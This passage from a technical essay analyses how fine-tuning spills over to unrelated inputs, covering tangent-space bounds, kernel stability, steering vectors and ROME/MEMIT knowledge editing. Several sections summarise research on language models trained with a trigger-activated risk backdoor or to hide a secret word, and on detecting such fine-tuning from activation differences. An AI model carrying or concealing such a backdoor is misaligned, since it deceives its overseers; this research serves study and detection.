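The squeezing effect is real spillover, but it isn't evidence for the whole-network view over the memory view. Ren derives it with fixed keys and a single trainable matrix, so it follows from the memory view too. The kernel affects only how far the effect spreads to other prompts.

### Tangent-space overlap

The A, K and G formula covers one training step. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) considered an entire run and proved a lower bound on how much a model's outputs must change on other inputs if fine-tuning fits its examples.

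The gradients at the training examples span a set of directions in the space of all weights, which Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. Every gradient step is a combination of these gradients, so if they hardly change during training, the weights move almost entirely within this space. Now take an evaluation population, such as all the inputs whose answers should stay the same. Moving the weights by one unit in a direction v changes the outputs on that population by an average squared amount E[(∇f(x)·v)²]. The tangent-space overlap γ is defined by the direction that disturbs the population least:

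γ² = the minimum of E[(∇f(x)·v)²] over all unit vectors v in the fine-tuning tangent space

If γ is large, every direction open to the training changes outputs on the population.

The proof is short for a linear model f(x) = θ·x, where the gradient at an input is the input itself. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, r₀ the list of initial errors, and Δ the total change in the weights.

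1. Fitting every example means that JΔ cancels the initial errors, so ‖JΔ‖ = ‖r₀‖.
2. If σ is the most that J can stretch any unit vector, then ‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖r₀‖/σ. The weights have to move at least this far.
3. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training inputs, so Δ lies in the fine-tuning tangent space.
4. By the definition of γ, the average squared change on the population is at least γ²‖Δ‖².
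5. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half that average, which gives

spillover ≥ ½ (γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

The minimum spillover therefore grows with the square of the product of overlap and initial residual. For a single training key of length one in a linear model, γ is the root-mean-square overlap between that key and the population's keys. In the earlier delta-rule example, a write with a residual of 3 at one key changed the output by 1.8 at another key, with an overlap of 0.6. If the second key is the whole population, γ is 0.6, σ is 1, and the bound is ½ × 1.8² = 1.62, which equals the actual spillover.

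For nonlinear models, the theorem has the same form with a different constant. It assumes that the gradients change slowly near the pretrained weights and that the initial errors are small enough that the weights barely move. Under these assumptions, the errors from treating the model as linear are too small to cancel the spillover. Small weight changes are therefore part of the proof that the model's other behaviour must change, even though people often take them as a sign that it is intact.

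A high overlap γ guarantees spillover, but a low γ does not rule it out, because γ depends on the least disruptive training direction. A single direction that has no effect on the population brings γ to zero, even if all the others cause heavy spillover. Adding examples to a training set can therefore lower γ but never raise it.

### Experiments with small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), and a small attention network. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers each. They pretrained on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, then changed the target outputs for 8 to 100 inputs from A and fine-tuned on those. They measured spillover as the average squared change in output on 1,000 inputs from B, over 40 trials per condition.

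In the main experiment, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace. As the number of directions shared by the two subspaces increased from zero to six, spillover with 32 training examples rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. Spillover closely followed the tangent-space overlap computed from the pretrained models. The ReLU network behaved similarly.

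These results are clear, but they support the memory view almost as well. Sharing directions between A and B raises both the ordinary inner products between their inputs and the tangent-space overlap. To separate the views, an experiment would have to hold key overlap fixed while varying how the later layers use each key.

Another experiment tested whether spillover is strongest for inputs close to the training examples. A and B had the same mean, but B's variance was up to dozens of times larger, so its inputs were further from those examples. Spillover increased with distance. This rules out closeness in input space as a general explanation, but not key overlap, because an inner product grows with the length of the vectors. In a linear model, doubling the length of an input doubles the change that fine-tuning makes to its output.

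Finally, Awasthi and colleagues fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The weights moved much less, but spillover remained large where overlap was large. This may be because a penalty can remove only unnecessary movement, and any update that fits the examples must still move the weights a minimum distance (step 2 of the proof). The result doesn't show whether such penalties help a language model keep its facts.

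The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it assumes squared error and training that fits the examples exactly. Fine-tuning a language model usually minimizes cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, and stops well before an exact fit. The proof also assumes gradient descent, but the pattern held in tests that used Adam, which suggests that it does not depend on the optimizer. None of the tests involved a language model, and Awasthi and colleagues present their account of emergent misalignment as plausible but unconfirmed.

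The restriction to few examples may be the most serious problem. The tangent space can have one dimension for every output at every training example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token answer has 20 million outputs. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with only about 40 million weights on an eight-billion-weight model. The tangent space for a handful of answers could therefore fill the space of trainable weights, and γ would probably be close to zero. A version of the theorem restricted to the directions in which the model has large errors might avoid this.

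### Does the kernel stay stable in language models?

A kernel computed before training is useful for forecasting only if it still describes the model later in the run. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) separate this into two conditions. Each step must change the outputs by about as much as the gradients imply, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training.

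They tested 14 language tasks on models trained to fill in missing words. Fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel implied, but only when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a film review and asking for "great" or "terrible". Their theory suggests this is because the pretrained model already has small errors when given a good prompt, so its weights don't need to move far. We should therefore trust the kernel least when fine-tuning teaches a model something to which it had given very low probability.

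Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early stage of training with Adam. It replaces the training input's gradient with the signs of its entries. For a single output, the formula uses only the sign of the residual, so a large error produces the same update as a small one. This is a problem for the memory view too.

The evidence from larger models looks more favourable. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for sentiment analysis of financial text, and compared the kernel during training with the initial one. The cosine similarity between the two matrices stayed above 0.99, so the kernel's pattern hardly changed, although its overall size did. They also proved that when the similarity is this high, training follows the initial kernel, up to a change in speed and an error term. At a cosine of 0.99, the error is at most about 14 per cent of the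 product of the initial kernel's size and the residual's size.

They used the initial kernel to choose general training examples to add to small specialist datasets. Average scores rose by 8.7 points for the Llama model and 5.1 for the Qwen model, compared with less than one point from the specialist data alone. Adding random general examples also helped, but less. So the kernel does seem to carry information about which examples help with which tasks.

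A high cosine is weaker evidence about spillover, however, because the largest entries of the matrix dominate it, while effects on unrelated inputs depend on the small entries. For example, in a kernel for two inputs, each might have a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.05 with the other. If the 0.05 became −0.05, training on one input would move the other in the opposite direction, yet the cosine between the old and new kernels would still be 0.995.

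In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned adapters on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights. They measured the distance between its outputs and those of a linearized copy, which uses the initial gradients throughout. On a sentiment task, the distance was 2.79 with ordinary fine-tuning. A strong penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduced it to 1.71 but lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent. A weak penalty increased the distance to 3.40, so the distance did not fall steadily as the penalty grew. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can be kept close to the linear approximation but does not stay there automatically.

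These findings are compatible, because a kernel can keep its pattern while its size changes, which makes a linearized model's outputs drift from the real model's. For short adapter runs, the initial kernel can probably rank training examples by their effect on a related input. It predicts the size of that effect less reliably, and for inputs unrelated to the training data, even the direction is uncertain.

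## The view that fine-tuning adds the same shift to every input

The memory view and the whole-network view both tie spillover to an input's similarity to the training examples. In a third view, similarity is unimportant because much fine-tuning adds a constant shift, meaning the same vector is added to a layer's output on every input. Such a vector is called a steering vector, because researchers can add one by hand to change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding this vector is equivalent to changing the layer's bias.

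In the running example, the shop's training data might mostly push the model towards a general state, such as answering as a shop assistant would. The push would be just as strong on a question about the library or a request for a poem. The answers could still change by different amounts, because later layers combine the push with other information about the input.

### When an adapter adds a constant vector

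Low-rank adapters are a convenient test case because they keep the change to a layer separate from the original weights. An adapter of rank one adds ΔW = baᵀ to the weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, it therefore adds this to the layer's output:

ΔWx = b(a·x)

The added vector always lies along b, and only its strength, a·x, depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If a·x is nearly the same for all inputs, the adapter adds a nearly constant vector.

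The table compares two adapters on the same three inputs. Both have b = (2, 1).

| Input x | a·x for a = (1, −1) | Vector added | a·x for a = (0.5, 0.5) | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | (4, 2) |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | (−4, −2) | 2 | (4, 2) |

The three inputs average (2, 2) and differ only along the direction (1, −1). The adapter with a = (1, −1) responds to these differences, so it shifts the first and last inputs in opposite directions. The adapter with a = (0.5, 0.5) responds only to what the inputs have in common, so it adds the same shift to all three. It can add a different shift to other inputs. For example, it would add (10, 5) to the input (5, 5).

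An adapter of rank r adds a sum of r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats these terms as conditional steering vectors, with the matrix A setting the conditions and B setting the directions. Two inputs x and x′ receive the same vector exactly when ΔW(x − x′) = 0. If the inputs have 4,096 dimensions, a rank-32 adapter maps a subspace of at least 4,064 dimensions to zero, so it can easily add the same vector to every input in a narrow set.

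A shared direction is weaker evidence for this view than a shared vector, because a rank-one adapter always changes activations along a single direction, even if it acts strongly on some inputs and has no effect on others. Reducing a real adapter to one vector also requires averaging, since its effect on later layers depends on the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) chooses the vector that fits best on average over a sample of activations, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) warns that large weight changes may not correspond to added vectors.

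### The first training step

Adapter training usually starts with A random and B zero. Let e be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, a gradient step with learning rate η changes A by η(Bᵀe)xᵀ, which is zero because B is still zero, and changes B by η e(Ax)ᵀ. After the step, the adapter adds this to the output for any input q:

BAq = η e (Ax·Aq)

The adapter has written the error into a memory, but under a random projection of the key that keeps only r numbers.

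Suppose A's entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/r, and x and q have length one and overlap ρ. Averaged over A, the projected overlap Ax·Aq is ρ. Its standard deviation, √((1 + ρ²)/r), measures how much the projection blurs the keys.

At rank 32, two keys with an overlap of 0.6 have a projected overlap of about 0.6 ± 0.21, and two orthogonal keys have a projected overlap of about 0 ± 0.18. In the full matrix, two random keys of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by 0.016. A rank-32 adapter can therefore still separate similar keys from unrelated ones, but accidental overlaps are about eleven times larger than in the full matrix.

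At rank one, each projected key is a single number, so projected keys can differ only in size and sign. For two keys with an overlap of 0.6, the two numbers have opposite signs for about 30 per cent of random choices of A, and training on one input then moves the other the wrong way. The contributions from a batch of training examples add up to one vector, b = η Σᵢ eᵢ(a·xᵢ), so the adapter cannot give two inputs unrelated corrections. A rank-32 adapter can make up to 32 independent corrections.

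These limits apply to the first step in a single matrix. Once B is no longer zero, A trains too. At rank one, a then moves towards inputs whose errors agree with b and away from those whose errors oppose it, so the adapter can become selective. Most runs also put adapters in every layer, each with its own random projection, which lets some of the accidental overlaps cancel. This seems to help a great deal. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained adapters on lookup tables of 500 entries. Rank-one adapters throughout the network answered 95 per cent correctly, as did rank-64 ones. Blurred keys should matter most for a single low-rank adapter in one layer, and some of the main evidence for constant shifts comes from such adapters.

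### Out-of-context reasoning with one vector

The view owes much to research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on its fine-tuning data to answer questions of a quite different kind. For example, a model that has learned only the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to name the city. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four tasks of this type with Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion weights:

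- **Risky or safe behaviour.** The model learns to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, with no label saying which is which. The test asks whether it describes itself as risky or safe.
- **Risk backdoor.** The model learns to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The test asks whether it reports having such a trigger.
- **Locations.** The model learns distances and compass directions between a codenamed city and known cities. The test asks for the city's name and other facts about it.
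- **Functions.** The model learns the outputs of a codenamed numerical function. The test asks for a description of the function in words or code.

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward blocks, either in all layers or in only one. On the risky-or-safe task, a single adapter in one of layers 20 to 30 did as well as adapters in every layer. On Functions and Locations, adapters in every layer failed the out-of-context test almost completely, but a single adapter passed it at least some of the time. They think the single adapter probably avoided overfitting.

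To find out what these single adapters were doing, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that each one added at the last 20 tokens of two passages, a training example and an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. For every task except the backdoor, they compared all 780 pairs among each adapter's 40 vectors. The absolute cosine similarity was almost always close to one.

This result is informative because a rank-64 adapter could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. But it only shows that the added vectors share a direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking its absolute value also ignores sign, so the result would be the same if the adapter added a large vector to one token, a tiny one to the next, and one pointing the opposite way to a third.

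Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the shift is constant. They extracted the common direction from an adapter, scaled it to the adapter's average strength, and added it to the original model. On the Functions task, this vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and generalized less well. The variation in strength that the extraction discarded may therefore have contributed to the adapter's performance.

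They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. On the three tasks that had no backdoor, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already represents the relevant concept, such as riskiness, and uses it in many tasks. Training would then find a vector that activates the concept, so the effects would appear wherever the model uses that concept.

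There are several exceptions to the simple picture of one general shift:

- On Functions and Locations, they added the trained vector only at the codename. That is a constant shift for one word, and it leaves prompts without the word alone.
- The trained vectors barely resembled the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for its codename. Repeating the training from a different random start also gave rather different vectors.
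- For the risky-or-safe task, the tokens closest to the extracted vector often made sense. The vector for safety was close to "cautious" and "lowering", though also to "clarinet". For the other tasks, the nearest tokens appeared meaningless.

### A constant vector can have conditional effects

In the backdoor task, the model should take risks only when the trigger is present. Adding a single vector at the last token of every prompt produced the right choice on nearly all new prompts of the same kind as the training data, even though the task seems to need a shift that depends on the input.

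Wang and colleagues propose that attention makes the effect of the same vector depend on whether the trigger is present. In their account, the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that attention retrieves information favouring the risky option only if the trigger appears earlier in the input. In support of this, they found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's queries at the last token throughout the network, though they describe this evidence as preliminary.

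Neither the vector nor the adapters made the model report its backdoor. Both scored below the original model on that test, so the task provides little evidence about whether constant shifts cause out-of-context reasoning. It does show that we cannot infer how a layer changed from the pattern of behaviour, because a constant shift is compatible with both behaviour that depends on a trigger and spillover that affects only some questions.

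### How much fine-tuning one vector can replace

Other 2025 work extended these results to new behaviours. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can describe habits that fine-tuning gave them, such as writing insecure code. They fine-tuned models using a rank-one adapter in a single layer, then tried to replace the adapter with one vector. The table gives the share of answers in which the model showed awareness of its habit. In the word game, the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word.

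| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Adding the adapter's direction at a fixed strength works about as well as letting the strength vary with the input. This is evidence that fine-tuning adds the same shift to every input, whereas finding a single direction is not, because a rank-one adapter can only have one. The vectors were also specific to their subject, with no general direction for self-awareness. Those for risky choices and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, and neither had much effect on the other's test.

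Mathematics is a harder test. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train one vector per layer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66 to 87 per cent, matching full fine-tuning. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 29 to 80 per cent, compared with 86 for full fine-tuning and 85 for a rank-4 adapter. An answer counted only if the model put it in a designated box, so some of these gains may come from learning the format.

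Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* that one vector per layer recovered over 85 per cent of the gains from reinforcement learning on most tasks. But when they changed only one layer, a constant vector worked well in the lower and middle layers and poorly near the output, where adapters still worked. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token, while keeping its direction fixed, improved results at all four late layers they tested. A control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not improve them. A constant shift probably relies on later layers to turn it into different effects for different inputs, and few layers remain near the output.

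Cai and colleagues also trained eight vectors in sequence for the same science task, forcing each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The first reached 67.5 per cent accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0. Wang and colleagues got different vectors from different random starts. Together, these results suggest that training finds one of many directions that work, which makes it harder to predict which one a run will find.

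### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds the same shift to every input, the shift should be visible on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, and six had learned to give harmful advice. The rest had learned to hide a secret word, except for one that had learned to love cats.

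They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' hidden vectors in the middle layer, then found the tokens each average difference most resembled. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of training and the model. Adding a magnified difference to the fine-tuned model made it write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, one model answered a request for a joke with something close to a cake recipe.

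An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the shift affects the model's predictions. In three models trained on false facts, they restored the original model's activation only along the direction of the shift. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse, but no more than after similar changes along unrelated directions.

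Their explanation is that every training document concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. If so, mixing ordinary text into the training data should weaken the traces, and it did. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 samples of web text weakened them substantially. With 80,000 samples added, steering with the difference had almost no effect in any of the three models, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest addition but also learned the false facts less well. The added text impaired learning considerably less in the other two models.

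The smaller effect in those two models is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only adds a constant shift. If the shift were all the models had learned, removing it should have weakened the false facts too.

### How separate writes can add up to one shift

The memory view can explain a nearly constant shift by building on the model of Palit and colleagues, in which all keys share a component. If that component is large, a linear memory adds almost the same shift to every input.

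Suppose that every key has length one and takes the form 0.8m + 0.6u. Here m is a direction shared by all inputs and u is a direction specific to one input, and all these directions are orthogonal. Any two different keys then overlap by 0.64. Now write 100 errors into the memory in one batch. For a new input, the change in the layer's output is

0.64 η Σᵢ eᵢ

This expression doesn't depend on the new input, so fine-tuning adds the same vector to the layer's output for every new input. For a training input xₖ, it adds that vector plus the input's own entry, 0.36 η eₖ. If the 100 errors all have length one and point the same way, the shared part has length 64η and the individual part only 0.36η. The layer's output therefore appears to shift by a constant vector, even though the layer has stored 100 separate entries.

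If the errors point in unrelated directions instead, their sum has a length of about 10, and the shared part is still about 18 times as long as the individual part. Writing random errors would also produce vectors with cosine similarities close to one, so a shared direction like the one Wang and colleagues found does not by itself show that the model has learned a general concept. Evidence for that has to come from how adding the vector to the model changes its behavior.

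The same arithmetic explains why adding ordinary text to the training data removes the traces. If the shift makes "cake" more probable in an article about football, training on that article makes it less probable again. This correction goes into the same component that the keys share, while the entries specific to cake documents mostly stay in place. The constant-shift view also predicts that the traces fade, because a constant push towards cakes no longer lowers the loss when the data includes ordinary text.

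The example assumes that every error stays at its initial size. Over a longer run, training first corrects the part that the errors have in common, as in Palit and colleagues' model, leaving errors specific to individual examples. The memory view therefore predicts that fine-tuning will look most like a constant shift in short runs and less like one in runs long enough to memorize many unrelated answers.

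### A measurement that could separate the accounts

An adapter's output splits exactly into a shared part and an input-specific part. If μ is the average key, then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. An experimenter can measure the size of each term and run the model with only one of them. Gröger and colleagues did this for rank-8 adapters on 18 models, using 17 question-answering and classification tasks and nine behaviours.

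On the tasks, the shared part accounted for 89 per cent of the adapter's average squared output. Low rank was not the cause, since the shared part rose to 95 per cent when the same matrices were trained without a rank limit on seven of the behaviours. The next table shows the share of the adapter's gain over the original model that remained after each intervention.

| Training goal | Shared part alone | Shared part removed |
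|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four styles, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| Three simple rules, such as repeating the input | 92% | 57% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table of arbitrary words | 64% | 19% |

The shared part alone is usually enough, but it is less clear whether it is necessary, because on the tasks either part can produce most of the gain. The figures also depend on how one calculates μ. Gröger and colleagues averaged the keys at the last token of each prompt. In a chat format that token is usually the same formatting marker, so those keys are probably unusually alike. When they averaged over all prompt positions instead, the shared part alone kept 70 per cent of the gain on the tasks, and removing it left 93 per cent.

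A comparison with untrained adapters supports the shared-key explanation. On the tasks, an adapter with random weights changed the hidden vectors of different inputs in similar directions. These changes had an average cosine of 0.84 with their mean, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters, so most of the agreement must come from the pretrained model and its inputs. Training determines the direction of the shift, because the shared part of a trained adapter had a cosine of 0.64 with a constant shift trained separately on the same task, compared with 0.06 for the random adapter.

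Training a constant shift directly, with one vector per layer, raised average accuracy on the tasks from 62.0 per cent for the original models to 74.6 per cent, about the same as rank-8 adapters (74.5). On tasks it was not trained on, each shift lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, the same as a random vector of equal length. So adding the same vector to every input can leave average accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged.

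A constant shift could even memorize about 200 arbitrary table entries. When one was trained on 8 of a table's 26 keys, the model correctly answered 28 per cent of questions about those keys and almost none about the others. The success of a constant shift therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned something general. The amount a shift could memorize was limited, which fits the memory view. An adapter reduced to its shared part kept 76 per cent of its gain on a table of 100 entries but 14 per cent on a table of 500.

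A constant shift also works only if the base model can use it. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on early versions of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, full adapters produced at least 40 of the scripts, but their shared part alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone produced 37 to 40.

The split cannot show where the shared part came from, since a learned general direction and many writes at similar keys would both contribute to ΔWμ. The two accounts make different predictions for inputs whose keys overlap little with the average training key. The memory view predicts a weaker shift on these inputs, or a reversed one if the overlap is negative, whereas a constant shift would stay the same.

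*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how fine-tuning makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to cave, meaning to follow a misleading cue in a prompt. Its results hint that the shift depends on the kind of input. Adding the average shift on multiple-choice prompts to the original model raised the caving rate from 0.18 to about 0.87. The average shift on generic prompts pointed in a similar direction (cosine about 0.7) but raised the rate only to 0.28.

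A fuller test would record every key and error signal during a fine-tuning run. For each new input, the experimenter would compare the layer's actual change with two predictions, one from the stored errors weighted by key overlap and one from a single average vector. The weighted sum is exact when the keys are fixed and plain gradient descent trains a full weight matrix, so its success in that case would not be evidence. A useful test needs a realistic run with an optimizer such as Adam and keys taken from the original model. The weighted sum is then only an approximation, because Adam rescales the updates and the keys drift during training. If it still predicted how the change varies from input to input, key overlap would be useful for forecasting spillover. If it did no better than the average vector, the constant-shift view would be equally accurate and simpler.

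## Do transformer layers behave like linear memories?

Knowledge editing changes one stored fact by computing a change to the weights, without ordinary training. The best-known methods assume that a layer is a linear associative memory, so their successes and failures are evidence about the memory view, particularly its prediction that a single association can be written into a layer.

### How ROME writes a fact

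Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one example, they changed the model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward block as the memory W. The key is the output of the block's nonlinear function, and the value is the vector the block adds to the hidden vector.

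Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit the model. This method first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves the internal vectors. A second run adds noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. Further runs add the same noise but restore some of the saved vectors, to find which ones bring the right answer back. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network raised this probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about a subject as the model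 processes the end of its name.

The edit itself has four steps:

1. Choose a middle layer and the last token of the subject's name.
2. Find the key k*. ROME places about 50 short random texts before the name, records the key at its last token each time, and averages the results.
3. Find the value v*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
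4. Find the matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise fits the stored pairs as closely as possible.

The last step is a constrained least-squares problem. If the columns of K and V are the stored keys and values, it minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the solution satisfies (ŴK − V)Kᵀ = Λk*ᵀ. If the original matrix already fits the stored pairs as well as any matrix can, then (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk*ᵀ. Choosing Λ to meet the constraint gives the update:

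Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C = KKᵀ, the sum of kkᵀ over all the stored keys, which measures how heavily those keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys that pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

This is a delta-rule write with the same residual as before, v* − Wk*, but an adjusted key. If the stored keys used every direction equally, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the update would be the ordinary delta rule with a step size that exactly removes the error. Otherwise, multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k* that lie in directions common among the stored keys and keeps the distinctive parts.

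The earlier example of keys with a shared component shows how much this can help. Suppose that k* and another key q each consist of 0.8 of a shared direction and 0.6 of a direction of their own, and that C is 16 in the shared direction and 1 in each of the others. A delta-rule write that fully corrects the output at k* also moves the output at q by 64 per cent of the correction, compared with 10 per cent for ROME's write. But ROME's write has a larger effect on unusual inputs. For an input that lies entirely along the direction specific to k*, it changes the output by 150 per cent of the correction, compared with 60 per cent for the delta rule.

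The derivation assumes that pretraining left W as the least-squares fit to the stored pairs. But the same formula follows if we only require the edit to return v* for k* while changing the layer's outputs for the stored keys as little as possible. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that pretraining found the least-squares fit.

### What a single edit tests

The new matrix is certain to return v* for k*, because matrix multiplication is linear regardless of what the matrix has learned. An experiment can instead test whether the model produces nearly the same key whenever the subject appears, whether other subjects have sufficiently different keys, and whether later layers use the new value as intended.

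Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test such edits, using 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. They score edits in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt. The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects that share the old answer, such as the Louvre after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, and measures how often the true answer is still more probable than the new one. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because they expected the neighbours' keys to be close to the edited key.

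The 2022 results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, come from 7,500 separate edits:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed the answer across different wordings and lowered the neighbourhood score by only 2.7 points. The gap between ROME and fine-tuning was even larger on GPT-J, which has six billion weights. Unrestricted fine-tuning on a single fact reduced the neighbourhood score from 83.0 to 10.3, while ROME reduced it to 78.9.

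These are old models, and the scores are generous, since the new answer only has to rank above the old one. The scores also don't measure whether the model picks up the consequences of a new fact, which edited models often fail to do. Still, they are good evidence that a feed-forward matrix can store a fact under a specific key. The edits would have failed on paraphrases if a subject's key varied a lot from sentence to sentence, and they would have changed the answers for neighbouring subjects if all subjects had much the same key.

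The fine-tuning rows are equally relevant, because fine-tuning also changed a single matrix of the same type. The memory view could explain the extra damage. Fine-tuning on the Space Needle sentence writes errors at every token position that influences the answer, including words like "is in downtown" that also appear in questions about the neighbours, while ROME writes only at the subject's last token. But ROME also adjusts its key by C, works in a different layer and doesn't use Adam to change the weights, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

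### Writing many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It drops the requirement that each new value be exact, and looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. If K₁ contains the new keys and R the new residuals, the change is

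Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again an estimate from ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations. The term K₁K₁ᵀ captures overlap among the new keys, so the method accounts for crosstalk between the new facts before writing them.

MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared after the last of these layers. The first layer then supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest. After updating each layer, MEMIT must run the model again to get new keys for the next one, because changing one layer's weights changes the keys of the layers above it.

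MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J. The model then correctly answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions and 89.7 per cent of their paraphrases, and its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy on the three sets of questions was 21.0, 19.6 and 0.9 per cent. The unrelated questions are a weak test of spillover because they cover a huge range of subjects and few are close to an edited one. ROME's collapse still shows that making 10,000 edits one at a time, even carefully, can destroy unrelated knowledge that computing the edits jointly preserves.

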